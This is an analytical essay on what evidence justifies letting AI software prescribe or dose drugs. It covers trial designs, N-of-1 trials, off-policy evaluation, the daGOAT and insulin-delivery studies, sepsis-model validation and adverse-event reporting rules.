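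Most existing trials use written cases, last a few hours or include far more errors than a doctor would normally see. None compares clinician approval with autonomous operation over a long period of ordinary treatment. *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure* (2026) recommends how to design experiments in which people use an algorithm repeatedly. A trial of AI prescribing would need this repeated use because clinicians' attention may fade slowly.

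Such a trial could start with renewals of common, low-risk drugs. For a year, researchers would randomly assign clinics to one of three arrangements:

1. Clinicians decide on renewals without AI.
2. The software decides, and a clinician must approve each decision before it takes effect.
3. The software decides alone and refers uncertain cases to a clinician.

Clinicians in the second group would have their usual workload and no extra time. The researchers would insert an error into about one in every 100 recommendations and measure the share of these errors that clinicians caught in the first and last months. They would also count the correct recommendations that clinicians rejected.

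A panel that did not know each clinic's arrangement would examine a random sample of decisions from all three groups, excluding the seeded ones. It would need the patient's full record and, ideally, a short telephone interview, since it would otherwise miss the same facts as the software. The panel would grade each error by its potential harm.

If the software made serious errors in 2% of decisions and clinician approval cut this to 1%, the panel would have to examine roughly 3,500 decisions in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. This figure allows for similarities between patients of the same clinician, to the same degree as the Kenyan trial did. Deaths and hospital admissions would be more meaningful outcomes, but they are so rare in primary care that, according to Agweyu and colleagues, a trial might need more than 100,000 patients to detect a modest effect.

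The researchers should agree in advance on what each result would mean. If clinics where clinicians approved each decision had clearly fewer serious errors than clinics where the software acted alone, and reviewers were still catching seeded errors after a year, there would be a strong case for requiring clinicians to approve every decision about those drugs. If the two groups had similar error rates, clinicians' time might be better spent on referred cases and audits, as Price suggests. If the catch rate began high and then fell, that would support close review for a limited period, followed by some other safeguard.

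The answer for blood pressure tablets would not settle the question for blood thinners or chemotherapy, where letting untested software act alone would be hard to justify. For those drugs, researchers could replace the third arrangement with shadow deployment and compare what the software would have done with what clinicians did.

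## What evidence justifies using the protocol on other patients?

When a patient recovers on an AI-guided protocol, doctors treating similar patients will want to use it again. Whether they should depends on what would have happened to the first patient without the protocol, and on how closely the next patient resembles the first.

### Why one recovery proves little

Many illnesses come and go by themselves. Suppose a woman averages 10 days of migraine a month and tries a new treatment after an unusually bad month with 15. She will probably have about 10 the next month even if the treatment does nothing. Statisticians call this regression to the mean, and it makes almost any treatment that people try when they feel worst look more effective than it is.

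Seriously ill patients also tend to receive several treatments at once. If a patient starts steroids, an antibiotic and an AI-selected drug in the same week and then recovers, doctors can't tell from the recovery alone which of them worked.

Selective reporting can also make a useless protocol look effective. Suppose 200 hospitals each try such a protocol on one patient, and one patient in ten recovers anyway. Doctors are much more likely to publish the 20 recoveries than the 180 failures.

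A team led by David Fajgenbaum at the University of Pennsylvania reported one patient's recovery in the *New England Journal of Medicine* in 2025. The patient had idiopathic multicentric Castleman disease, in which an overactive immune system damages the organs, and was about to enter hospice care. A machine-learning tool had scored about 4,000 existing drugs as possible treatments for the disease and ranked adalimumab, an arthritis drug, highest. The patient took it and was still in remission almost two years later.

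This is better evidence than most single cases provide, because the remission was long and the team also found laboratory signs that TNF, the protein adalimumab blocks, plays a part in severe cases. A doctor could reasonably try the drug on another patient who had run out of options. But to learn how often it works, researchers would have to count the patients who took it and did not improve. To judge the tool, they would also have to count the failures among its other top suggestions.

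One or two recoveries can be convincing when untreated patients almost never recover and the change is fast and large. Before 1922, children with type 1 diabetes nearly always died, so doctors did not need a randomised trial to see that insulin worked. Few AI-guided protocols are likely to have such obvious effects, because most choose among existing drugs and doses.

### Testing the protocol within one patient

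An N-of-1 trial compares two treatments in the same person. The man with epilepsy in the tribunal example could take part in one. The AI system would set his doses for one week and his neurologist would set them for another, with a coin toss deciding who went first. They would repeat this pair of weeks five more times. Someone who did not know who had set the doses would count his seizures, leaving out the first few days of each week while the previous doses wore off.

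If the system were no better than the neurologist, it would have a 1 in 64 chance (about 1.6%) of winning all six pairs. It would have about an 11% chance of winning at least five, so five wins would be only moderate evidence. Randomising the order makes a natural improvement, or a recovery from an unusually bad spell, as likely to favour the neurologist as the system.

Six pairs would take 12 weeks, but the tribunal's order in the example lasted only 28 days, which is enough for two pairs. An ineffective system would do better in both pairs by chance a quarter of the time. A tribunal that wanted to know whether the protocol worked for this man would have to allow a longer trial.

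The method suits long-term conditions that stay fairly stable and treatments whose effects start and stop quickly. It can be used for epilepsy, chronic pain and high blood pressure, but not for sepsis, because the patient will have recovered or died before the second period. It also can't be used for treatments that cure the disease or do permanent damage.

The British trial SAMSON, which Wood, Howard and colleagues reported in 2020, shows how useful the method can be. It enrolled 60 people who had given up statins, which lower cholesterol, because of side effects. Over a year, each had four months of a statin, four of a dummy tablet and four of no tablet, in random order, and scored their symptoms every day from 0 to 100. The average score was 8.0 with no tablet, 15.4 with the dummy and 16.3 with the statin. Most of the increase with the statin therefore also occurred with the dummy. Participants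 saw their own results, and six months after the trial, half of them had restarted a statin.

### From a series of patients to the next one

A single N-of-1 trial provides evidence about only one patient. If researchers run the same trial in many patients, they can estimate both the average benefit and how much the benefit varies from person to person. An ordinary randomised trial is good for estimating the average but much worse for estimating the variation, because each patient usually receives only one of the treatments.

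Suppose the average benefit is 4 points on a symptom scale, and patients' true benefits follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 5 points. A benefit of zero is then 0.8 standard deviations below the average, so about 79% of new patients would benefit and 21% would do worse on the protocol. Even a series large enough to establish the average exactly would not reduce the 21%, because it comes from real differences between patients.

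Researchers can improve treatment for the next patient by looking for characteristics, such as kidney function or seizure type, that predict who benefits. Alternatively, the patient can have their own N-of-1 trial, and the doctor can combine its results with those from the series.

Suppose a new patient's trial has a standard error of 3 points, which measures how far chance might have moved the result. If she did 2 points worse on the protocol, the chance that it truly helps her falls from 79% to about 44%. If she did 6 points better, it rises to about 98%. A poor result in one short trial should make her doctor doubtful, but the results from other patients still count as evidence.

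These calculations apply only to patients who could have been in the series. If all the participants were adults at a specialist epilepsy centre, the 79% is only a guess for a child at a district hospital.

### Testing on old records

Most developers start with records because this exposes no patient to the system. The developers of daGOAT, a Chinese system, did this before testing it in patients. It predicts severe acute graft-versus-host disease, a complication of stem cell transplants in which the donor's immune cells attack the patient's body. Liu, Cao and colleagues built it from the records of 584 adults and 45 children at one hospital in Tianjin (*Dynamic forecasting of severe acute graft-versus-host disease after transplantation*, 2022). About 16% of the adults had developed the severe form.

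The daGOAT system updates a risk score daily from blood counts, vital signs and other measurements over the previous 14 days. The researchers reported its accuracy as an AUROC, the chance that a patient who develops the disease has a higher score than one who does not. Random guessing would give 0.5 and a perfect system 1. In adults, daGOAT performed best on day 23 after the transplant, with an AUROC of 0.78 in repeated tests within the older records and 0.94 in the 65 most recent patients.

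The 0.94 result is an unreliable guide to future performance. If the usual 16% applied, only about 10 of those 65 patients had the severe disease, so one or two different cases could have changed the result a lot. Patients in the top sixth of scores had about twice the risk of the others over the next two weeks in the older records, and about 18 times the risk in the recent ones, with a confidence interval from 4 to 86. The children's test reached a perfect 1.00 but included only six children.

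Validation also applies only to the outcome tested. Liu and colleagues tried an existing blood test score on 67 adults from their study. The score was good at predicting death from causes other than relapse (0.86) but no better than chance at predicting severe graft-versus-host disease (0.49).

Even an excellent forecast does not show that acting on it helps patients. A drug that suppresses the immune system might prevent the disease in high-risk patients but also cause infections. The old records can't establish whether the benefit outweighs the harm if few high-risk patients received the drug. Liu and colleagues recognised this and called for validation at other hospitals and a prospective test of whether treating high-risk patients reduced early deaths.

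### Estimating outcomes from doctors' past decisions

Off-policy evaluation tries to get more out of old records. It estimates how patients would have done under the protocol from what happened when clinicians happened to make the same decisions. The usual method gives each patient's record an importance weight:

w = (p₁/q₁) × (p₂/q₂) × … × (pₖ/qₖ)

Here k is the number of decisions in the record. For each decision, p is the probability that the protocol would have done what the clinician did, given what was known at the time, and q is the probability that clinicians would have done it. The estimated average outcome under the protocol is then:

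(w₁Y₁ + w₂Y₂ + … + wₙYₙ) / n

Y is a patient's outcome and n is the number of patients. The weights correct for how rarely clinicians did what the protocol recommends. If they did it a quarter of the time, each matching record represents four patients.

Because the probabilities multiply across decisions, the estimate can depend on very few patients. Suppose a protocol always makes one definite choice, and clinicians matched it with probability 0.5 at each of ten decisions. The chance that a record follows the protocol throughout is 0.5¹⁰, or 1 in 1,024. Of 10,000 records, about 10 would match, each with a weight of 1,024, and the other 9,990 would have a weight of zero. One death among the 10 patients would give an estimated death rate of about 10%, and two would give about 20%.

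With a match probability of 0.9, about 3,500 of the 10,000 records would follow the protocol, which is enough for a useful estimate. So the method works best for protocols that differ only slightly from what clinicians already do. Techniques such as capping the largest weights can make the estimate more stable, but they usually introduce bias or rely on a model of how patients respond.

The records may also omit something that affected both the treatment decision and the outcome, and adding more records does not fix this. For example, doctors might withhold a blood thinner from patients who look frail without recording that impression. The patients who received the drug would then have been healthier to begin with, so a protocol that gave it to everyone would look safer than it is.

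Komorowski and colleagues used this kind of evaluation for their "AI Clinician", published in 2018, which recommended doses of fluids and blood pressure drugs for sepsis every four hours. On old records, it appeared to do better than the doctors. The following year, Gottesman and colleagues warned in *Guidelines for reinforcement learning in healthcare* that the number of patients whose recorded treatment matches a system's recommendations falls rapidly as decisions accumulate. Three days of treatment involve 18 four-hour decisions, so even if doctors agreed with a system 80% of the time, fewer than 2% of patients would have received the treatment it recommended throughout. A good result on old records can justify a careful prospective study, but it is poor grounds for treating anyone without supervision.

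### Shadow deployment and supervised use

Shadow deployment, one of the FDA's forms of clinical confirmation, tests the system on current patients. It can reveal practical problems that don't appear in tidy old records, such as a laboratory result that arrives six hours late. It also gives a fair count of how often the system and the clinicians disagree. But when they disagree, the patient receives the clinician's treatment, so shadow deployment can't show how the system's choice would have affected the patient.

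Supervised use provides some of this evidence, because some patients now receive treatment that the system chose. But the results can make the system look safer than it would be without supervision. Suppose the system proposes 12 dangerous doses among 3,000 patients and the supervising doctors stop 8 of them. Four patients, or 0.13%, receive a dangerous dose. Without the doctors, the rate would be 0.4%, three times as high. The hospital therefore has to record what the system proposed as well as what patients received.

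Supervised use without a comparison group can't show that patients do better than they would have with ordinary care. It is mainly useful for finding frequent errors and estimating how common they might be.

### How much a clean record proves

Even if the supervisors find no serious errors, the true error rate could still be above zero. If the rate is p, the chance of no errors in n independent cases is (1 − p)ⁿ. The highest rate still reasonably compatible with finding no errors is the one that makes this chance 5%. That rate is about 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three.

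| Cases without a serious error | Highest error rate not excluded at 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| 100 | 3% |
| 250 | 1.2% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |
| 30,000 | 0.01% |

Even if all 250 cases in Utah's first phase were free of serious errors, the true error rate could still be as high as about 1.2%. At that rate, a service handling 100,000 prescriptions a year would make 1,200 serious errors annually. Ruling out a rate of 1 in 1,000 takes about 3,000 cases with no serious errors, or about 4,700 with one.

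These figures are optimistic because they assume reviewers notice every error. If reviewers caught only 65%, the proportion of CORA's wrong answers that dermatologists resisted, finding no errors in 250 cases would still be consistent with a true error rate of up to about 1.8%. Ruling out a rate of 1 in 1,000 would require about 4,600 cases with no errors found.

The test cases must also resemble the cases the protocol will handle later. If only 10 of the 250 patients took blood thinners, no errors among those 10 would still be consistent with an error rate of up to about 26% for blood thinners. Pooling them with 240 easy renewals makes the system look better tested than it is. Updating the system halfway through causes a similar problem, because only the later cases test the new version.

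Whether a 1.2% error rate is acceptable depends on the harm an error can cause. A regulator might tolerate it for an acne cream that stings. For a drug that can cause a fatal bleed, even 0.1% might be too high unless ordinary care was worse.

### The daGOAT trial

Very few researchers have tested AI prescribing on patients prospectively. LaRocco and colleagues cite a 2023 review of AI and medication in primary care that found no studies of highly autonomous systems. They know of only one published prospective trial of autonomous AI prescribing, a trial of daGOAT that Chen and colleagues reported in *Nature Communications* in 2025.

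The system's forecast determined each patient's dose of ruxolitinib, a drug that suppresses the immune system. According to ClinicalTrials.Veeva's copy of the trial's registry entry, *Prevention of Severe Acute Graft-versus-host Disease in Adult Patients*, 115 people over 16 enrolled at the Tianjin hospital. High-risk patients were to take 5 mg twice a day and moderate-risk patients 2.5 mg twice a day, both until at least day 60 after the transplant. Low-risk patients received the usual prevention. Doctors could halve the dose or stop the drug if a patient's white cells fell dangerously low.

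"Autonomous" needs some qualification. The system monitored more than 140 changing measurements, far more than a doctor could weigh at once, but physicians and patients could modify or decline its prescriptions, as two of the researchers explain in Chen and Gale (2026), *Physician-complementing artificial intelligence in haematology*. Most accepted them, and Zhang, Qi and colleagues (2026) add in *Receptiveness of physicians towards artificial intelligence-driven drug prescription* that compliance was high. The trial is therefore good evidence that specialists and their patients will accept AI prescribing in this setting, although their acceptance does not show that the prescriptions were right.

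The trial had no control group. The hospital's protocol, *A prospective, single-arm clinical trial of prevention of severe acute graft-versus-host disease* (2024), instead based the number of participants on the hospital's past rate of severe disease, 18%. At that rate, about 21 of 115 patients would develop it, and the probability of 10 or fewer doing so by chance would be below 1%.

Other explanations would remain. Transplant care improves over time, and the rate among the 584 adults in the earlier records was 16%, not 18%. The trial also admitted only patients who could take tablets, which may have left out some of the sickest. A fair historical comparison would have to exclude similar patients.

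A second gap is that the trial tested the drug and the forecast together, because everyone the system rated as moderate or high risk was meant to receive ruxolitinib. Even if the treatment clearly worked, giving every patient a low dose might have prevented just as much disease, in which case the AI would add nothing. To find out, researchers would need to compare AI-guided doses with both usual care and the same drug given to everyone.

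A later study of daGOAT, listed on Syfrah, has two groups and measures how many patients develop severe disease within 100 days. It will be much more informative if it assigns patients to the groups at random. Detecting a fall from 18% to 9% with 80% power would take about 220 patients in each group. The hospital's records included 65 suitable adults from five months in 2020 and 2021, so at that pace recruitment would take almost three years even if everyone agreed to take part. Several hospitals together could finish sooner, and their results would also show whether the system works outside Tianjin.

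In *Factors Affecting the Receptiveness of Chinese Internists and Surgeons*, Shen, Gong and colleagues (2025) call the trial a "proof-of-concept study" and say that its conclusion about acceptance needs testing in other clinical settings.

Children also had a separate trial, with its own protocol (2023) and a past rate of severe disease of 26%. The earlier records support this separation, because half of the severe cases in children had appeared by day 17, while three-quarters of those in adults appeared after day 24. The later study starts using the forecasts on day 17, which for children would be after about half of those affected were already ill.

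### Automated insulin delivery

Automated insulin delivery went through more of these steps than any other treatment in which software sets the dose. It began with simulation. Researchers at the universities of Virginia and Padua built a computer model of type 1 diabetes with 300 virtual adults, adolescents and children, and in 2008 the FDA accepted it as a substitute for animal tests of dosing algorithms. Developers could discard an algorithm that gave a virtual child too much insulin before trying it on a real child. They still needed human trials because real patients forget to enter meals or pull out the tube in their sleep, and the model did not simulate this.

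Early human studies were short and closely supervised, often in hospitals or hotels, and larger studies at home followed. In 2016, Bergenstal and colleagues reported on a study without a control group in which 124 people used Medtronic's system for three months. None had a severe episode of low blood sugar in 12,389 patient-days. By the rule of three, the true rate could still be as high as about 9 episodes per 100 people per year, or somewhat higher if episodes cluster in the same people.

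Randomised trials could then show whether patients did better than they would have without the system. In *Six-Month Randomized, Multicenter Trial of Closed-Loop Control in Type 1 Diabetes*, Brown and colleagues (2019) assigned 112 people to the Control-IQ system and 56 to a pump and glucose sensor without automatic control. The Control-IQ group's blood sugar was in the target range 61% of the time before the trial and 71% during it, while the other group's stayed at 59%. After adjustment, the difference was 11 percentage points, or more than two and a half hours a day.

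That trial covered people aged 14 and over. Instead of assuming that the result would hold for everyone, researchers ran new randomised trials for younger children and for type 2 diabetes, led by Breton in 2020, Wadwa in 2023 and Kudva in 2025:

| Patients | Participants | Length | Extra time in the target range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Type 1 diabetes, aged 14 and over | 168 | 6 months | 11 points |
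| Type 1 diabetes, aged 6 to 13 | 101 | 16 weeks | 11 points |
| Type 1 diabetes, aged 2 to 5 | 102 | 13 weeks | 12 points |
| Type 2 diabetes, adults | 319 | 13 weeks | 14 points |

There was good reason to run the later trials, even though the benefit turned out to be similar each time. An algorithm that was safe for adults could have been dangerous for a two-year-old, who may need a tiny fraction of an adult's insulin and can't explain that she feels shaky. The trials were also small, because the effect was large and every participant produced a glucose reading every few minutes.

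Many AI-guided protocols will be harder to test this way. Insulin changes blood sugar within hours, a sensor measures the result, and the software can correct a slightly wrong dose at the next reading. When software chooses an antidepressant, the result takes weeks to appear and may depend on much else in the patient's life. The insulin trials show how to extend a protocol step by step, but they aren't evidence that other dosing software deserves the same trust.

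### A sepsis model at new hospitals

External validation means testing a system on patients from a hospital that played no part in its development. Researchers often neglect it. Fan and colleagues found that studies of medical AI agents assessed it less consistently than task performance.

The best-known warning concerns a sepsis prediction program that Epic, a large American supplier of electronic health records, offered to hundreds of hospitals. Epic reported an AUROC of 0.76 to 0.83. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients* (Wong et al., 2021) found an AUROC of 0.63 across 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan. The program raised alerts in 18% of all stays but missed 67% of the patients with sepsis.

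Some of the gap probably came from different definitions of sepsis rather than different patients. Even so, doctors at Michigan had to work with the program as it performed there. Lyons and colleagues (2023) later studied the program at nine hospitals in one American network and found that its AUROC ranged from 0.55 to 0.73. Testing the program at one hospital would therefore not have been enough, even for hospitals with the same owner.

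A system's performance can also change within the same hospital. Finlayson and colleagues reported in 2021 that the University of Michigan's hospital switched off its sepsis alerts in April 2020 because COVID-19 had changed the mix of patients and the program was raising too many false alarms. A successful test in 2019 would not have prevented this, so hospitals need to keep comparing predictions with outcomes for as long as they use the system.

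Epic overhauled the program in 2022. STAT, a medical news site, reported that the company had adopted a more widely accepted definition of sepsis, made the program rely less on doctors' antibiotic orders and recommended that each hospital train it on data from its own patients before use. The old results should therefore not be treated as evidence against the new version. But training at each hospital makes local testing more necessary, because the program may then behave differently from one hospital to another.

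Moving daGOAT to another hospital could be harder still. In the test on recent adult patients, it came close to its best performance only when it had at least 80% of its measurements, so a hospital that collected half of them would probably get worse forecasts. Chen and Gale acknowledge that they write from the perspective of well-resourced centres with sophisticated electronic records, and that their expectations might not hold elsewhere.

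Zhang and colleagues surveyed 2,708 physicians across China. 48% said it was important to them that a prescribing system's developers had used data from patients like those they treat, and 39% wanted the system validated in a Chinese group of patients. A national study would still not show how the system performed at a particular rural hospital.

### When there are too few patients for a trial

Some diseases are too rare for a randomised trial. In February 2026, the FDA published a draft approach to this problem, *Considerations for the use of the Plausible Mechanism Framework*, which covers treatments designed for one or a few patients with a known genetic fault. In its 2026 summary, the law firm Ropes & Gray traces the approach to an article that FDA officials published in the *New England Journal of Medicine* in November 2025.

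The best-known example is a baby called KJ, who was born with severe CPS1 deficiency. His liver could not safely remove the ammonia the body makes from protein, and about half of babies with the disease die in early infancy. Doctors in Philadelphia designed a gene-editing drug to correct one of his mutations and first gave it to him in February 2025. Within seven weeks he could eat more protein and needed half as much of his ammonia-lowering medicine.

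By the usual standard this is one recovery. What makes it more persuasive is the chain of evidence behind it. Under the FDA's approach, a developer would have to establish roughly the following:

1. The patient has a specific abnormality that clearly causes the disease. AABB's *FDA Issues Draft Guidance Establishing Framework for Individualized Gene Therapies* (2026) says that it may be genetic, cellular or molecular.
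2. The treatment acts directly on that abnormality or on the step in the disease closest to it.
3. Doctors know how the disease normally progresses without treatment, so they can compare the patient with similar untreated patients.
4. The treatment reached its target. Pharmaceutical Commerce's *How the FDA's Plausible Mechanism Framework Is Shaping Ultra-Rare Disease Drug Development* (2026) gives successful gene or RNA editing as one way to show this.
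5. The patient improved in a way that matters, or the disease stopped getting worse when it would normally have done so.

Each piece of evidence addresses a reason to doubt a single case. If untreated babies never improve, a treated baby's improvement is unlikely to be natural recovery, and proof that the drug edited the gene makes it harder to credit another treatment. Selective reporting is still a danger, so companies would need to disclose the patients in whom the same method failed.

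Companies must still meet the legal standard of "substantial evidence of effectiveness", according to AGG's *New Frontier*, though biological measurements and comparisons with untreated patients may help them do so when conventional trials are not feasible. Faegre Drinker's *FDA Publishes Long-Awaited Draft Guidance on "Plausible Mechanism Framework"* (2026) says the approach is meant for severely debilitating or life-threatening conditions and focuses on gene editing and RNA-based drugs. The firm expects it to help "platform" technologies, which reuse most of one treatment in the next. For example, the developers of KJ's drug could keep its delivery system and most of the editor for another child, and change the short piece of RNA that guides the editor to the mutation.

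An AI-guided protocol resembles a gene-editing platform in that the same software produces a different treatment for each patient. But the comparison is limited, because a gene-editing developer can check that the drug corrected the fault that causes the disease. When a model bases a dose only on patterns in past records, there may be no such fault to check.

The approach could still help with some AI suggestions. If an AI system proposes a drug for a rare disease and laboratory tests show that the drug blocks the process causing it, the case for trying it on a second patient is stronger, regardless of where the idea came from. Adalimumab for Castleman disease has some evidence of this kind, though it is much weaker than the evidence for a treatment that corrects a single known mutation. Skipping a trial is harder to justify for common illnesses, because plausible treatments often fail and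 there are plenty of patients to test them on.

### When the patients, the hospital or the software change

The amount of new evidence required for a change should depend on what changed and how badly the system could hurt someone. The table gives a reasonable minimum for a system that already has good evidence for its original use.

| What changes | Evidence needed before the system acts without prior approval |
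|---|---|
| The kind of patient, such as children instead of adults | A new comparative trial if a wrong decision could cause serious harm. If the harm is minor and reversible, supervised use with every decision reviewed may be enough. |
| The hospital, with similar patients | Shadow deployment on local cases, then a period of supervised use |
| The software version, with the same task | A comparison of the old and new versions on stored cases, with clinicians reviewing the cases where they differ, then shadow deployment |
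| The task, such as starting a drug instead of renewing it | The full sequence from old records to a trial |

A new hospital can work out how long its shadow deployment should last. To estimate the share of sepsis cases a program detects to within about 10 percentage points, it needs about 60 patients with sepsis if the true share is near 80%. At Michigan's rate of 7%, that means about 900 hospital stays. A large hospital could finish in a few weeks, while a rural one might take most of a year. The rural hospital would do better to pool its cases with similar hospitals nearby.

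Evaluating a new version of the protocol can focus mostly on the decisions that changed. If the old and new versions agree on 9,850 of 10,000 stored cases, clinicians can review the other 150 without knowing which version made which recommendation. Earlier evidence still counts for the kinds of case where the versions agree, but the count of safe cases should restart from zero for the kinds where they differ.

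A company that rewrites the questions a conversational system asks should also test the new version in supervised use, because stored cases don't contain patients' answers to the new questions.

A change of patient is the hardest change to judge because almost every patient differs in some way from those in the trial. A 66-year-old's age need not require new evidence if their kidneys, other illnesses and medicines are like those of the 65-year-olds who took part. A difference matters when it could alter how the drug works, how the disease progresses or what the software can measure. When daGOAT moved from adults' records to children's, the disease and hospital were the same, but the timing of the illness differed enough to need a new schedule.

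Hospitals should also avoid changing several things at once. If a hospital introduces a new software version on the day it extends the protocol to children, and the error rate then doubles, it will not know which change was responsible. It could first run the new version on adults, whose results under the old version it already knows, and include children once it has confirmed that the adults' results are no worse.

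## Who reports harm, who can stop the protocol and who is liable?

Even a large trial will miss a harm that affects one patient in several thousand. Once doctors use the protocol widely, someone has to notice such a harm and report it to a body that can act. Someone also has to pay for the patient's losses.

### From the bedside to the regulator

Suppose a hospital uses AI software to set the rate of heparin, a blood thinner that patients with clots receive through a drip. A common starting rate is 18 units per kilogram of body weight per hour. After an update, the software treats weights in pounds as kilograms. A man who weighs 70 kg, or 154 pounds, should receive 1,260 units an hour, but the pump delivers 2,772. He bleeds into his brain and survives with a weak arm.

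The nurse is the first to see the effects of the bleed and can stop the pump without asking anyone. But heparin sometimes causes bleeding even at the right dose, so she may not suspect the software. A pharmacist who recalculated the dose would find the error. If nobody recalculates it, the hospital will probably record a drug side effect, and the software's manufacturer may never hear about it.

Once the hospital realises that the software may have contributed, the legal deadlines begin:

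| Place | What the hospital must do | What the manufacturer must do |
|---|---|---|
| United States | Report a serious injury to the manufacturer within 10 working days. Report a death to the FDA as well. | Report to the FDA within 30 days, or 5 working days if it must act to prevent an unreasonable risk of substantial harm to the public |
| European Union | Follow national law, which in some countries, such as Germany and France, requires a report | Report to the national authority within 15 days, 10 days for a death or an unexpected serious decline in health, or 2 days for a serious threat to public health |
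| Great Britain | Staff can report to the MHRA through its voluntary Yellow Card scheme | Report to the MHRA within the same three limits as in the EU |

Part 803 of the FDA's regulations gives the hospital 10 working days to report to the manufacturer, which then has 30 calendar days to report to the FDA. The FDA could therefore first hear about the man six weeks after the hospital suspected the software. In the EU, Article 87 of the Medical Device Regulation would probably give the manufacturer 10 days. Great Britain adopted its current deadlines in June 2025. In England, a separate duty of candour also requires the hospital to tell the patient what happened.

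Near misses are more likely to go unreported. If the pharmacist had corrected the rate before the drip started, the American hospital would have had no federal duty to report the fault. The manufacturer would have had to report it if it had found out, because the same fault could kill someone next time.

The EU's AI Act adds little to this for medical devices. Article 73 requires the provider of a high-risk system to report serious incidents, normally within 15 days. For medical devices, this duty covers only breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights, such as when a system gives one ethnic group worse treatment. Physical injuries are still reported under device law. The Article 73 duty will not apply to medical devices until the high-risk rules reach them on 2 August 2028, and it may never apply directly if the Commission's proposed revision of device law passes. That revision would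 also extend the ordinary limit for reporting device incidents from 15 days to 30.

### Where nobody has a clear duty to report

Part 803's reporting rules cover only devices, so a company whose decision-support software is exempt has no duty to report under them. American doctors' offices also have no duty to report, because the rule for "user facilities" covers hospitals, nursing homes and similar institutions. A family doctor who sees a patient harmed by a device may report it voluntarily.

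An AI system that deals directly with patients at home is even harder to monitor. Doctronic's executives would not tell Perrone whether they had sought the FDA's permission. If the company does not treat its software as a device, its main reporting duties come from its contract with the state.

That contract requires Doctronic to tell the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy about complaints, and about adverse health outcomes resulting from a renewal, once it learns of them. The contract sets no deadline for these reports. Doctronic also sends monthly data and must submit a final report, covering any lawsuits, within 30 days of the pilot's end. Patients can complain directly to the state.

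A patient who bled after the system renewed a blood thinner would probably go to an emergency department. Staff there might see only a physician's name on the bottle and would have no particular reason to contact Doctronic. After three months, the state said it had received no reports of serious safety incidents, but a search of hospital records would be stronger evidence because incidents like this could go unreported. *AI in Clinical Medicine*, a slide presentation on a Utah government website, lists the lack of standard reporting for near misses and adverse events as a gap in regulation.

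Other harms would go unreported because they would not look like incidents. *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026), a summary of an opinion article in *JAMA Health Forum*, points out that doctors use expiring prescriptions to bring patients in for check-ups. If an AI system renews a man's blood pressure prescription, he might skip the check-up and miss a cancer screening.

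### What the regulator may order

Before the regulator stops a device because of a report, it has to decide whether the device probably caused the harm and whether the device could cause it again.

In the heparin case, the manufacturer would probably withdraw the update within hours of understanding the fault. If it refused, the FDA could order it to stop distributing the software and to tell hospitals to stop using it. The company would have a right to a hearing within 10 days, after which the FDA could order a recall. For many devices, the FDA can also require a study of how they perform after sale.

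An EU national authority can require the manufacturer to correct the device, restrict its sale or withdraw it, and must tell the other member states. The MHRA has similar powers in Great Britain.

Software is easier to recall than a hip implant because the company can often restore the previous version remotely. But the hospital can usually act before the company or the regulator. A night-shift pharmacist with authority to switch off the software would protect the next patient weeks before a report was due at the FDA.

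### How well reporting works

Manufacturers often miss their deadlines for reporting adverse events. *Late adverse event reporting from medical device manufacturers to the US Food and Drug Administration* (Everhart et al., 2025) examined more than 4 million reports about all kinds of devices from 2019 to 2022. Manufacturers sent 71% of the reports within 30 days and about 14% late, including 9% that took more than six months. The rest had missing or invalid dates.

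The reports also contain little information about the part AI played. In 2024, Handley and colleagues read 429 FDA safety reports about AI devices. They judged that about a quarter might involve the AI and that a third contained too little information to tell. *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices* (Babic and colleagues, 2025) examined reports on AI devices authorised from 2010 to 2023 and concluded that the reporting system could not properly assess their safety. A handful of products accounted for nearly all the reports. Many failures of the other products probably went unreported, though those products may have been very safe.

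Recalls are a second measure. *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Medical Devices* (Lee and colleagues, 2025) found 182 recalls involving 60 of 950 devices. Devices without reported clinical validation were more likely to be recalled. About 43% of the recalls came within a year of authorisation, which is a reason to watch a new system most closely in its first year. However, a recall can also mean that a company was monitoring its product well.

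A Reuters investigation in February 2026 showed how hard the reports are to interpret. It examined TruDi, a navigation system that shows surgeons where their instruments are during sinus operations. Its maker, Acclarent, added AI in 2021. Before then, the FDA had received eight reports about TruDi, seven of malfunctions and one of an injury. It later received at least 100 reports of malfunctions and adverse events. At least 10 people were injured between late 2021 and November 2025, including two who had strokes after surgeons damaged a major artery. Both sued, and one lawsuit alleged that the product had arguably been safer before AI was added.

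Integra LifeSciences, which bought Acclarent in 2024, told Reuters that the reports showed only that surgeons were using TruDi when something went wrong. It said there was no credible evidence that the system or its AI had caused any injury. In response to a report that its AI software had mislabelled parts of a fetus on ultrasound scans, Samsung Medison said the report did not indicate a safety problem and that the FDA had not asked it to act.

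Integra is right that the reports cannot establish the cause. The rise from 8 to 100 could partly reflect more operations with TruDi, and surgeons injured arteries in sinus surgery long before AI. But after four years of reports, regulators should be able to compare injury rates with and without the AI. They would need manufacturers to report how many procedures used each software version, as well as how many went wrong.

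### What a sample of cases can find

A regulator need not wait for reports if independent clinicians regularly check the system's decisions. In the third phase of Utah's pilot, physicians are to review between 5% and 10% of renewals each month. The chance that a random sample includes at least one harmful error is:

1 − (1 − s)ᵏ

Here, s is the share of cases that clinicians review, and k is the number of errors among all cases. If they review 10% of cases and there are 5 errors, the chance of seeing at least one error is 1 − 0.9⁵, or 41%. The other 59% of the time, they would see no errors even if they checked every sampled case perfectly.

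The last column of the table assumes that reviewers recognise 65% of the errors they see, roughly the rate at which dermatologists in an earlier experiment resisted wrong AI answers.

| Share reviewed | Chance of including at least one of 5 errors | Errors needed for a 90% chance | Errors needed if reviewers recognise 65% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 23% | 45 | 70 |
| 10% | 41% | 22 | 35 |
| 20% | 67% | 11 | 17 |
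| 50% | 97% | 4 | 6 |

If reviewers check a 10% sample, 22 patients would have to receive a harmful decision before the reviewers had a 90% chance of seeing even one. They might then dismiss it as an isolated mistake. One error in a sample of 100 is compatible with a true error rate from below 0.1% to about 5%.

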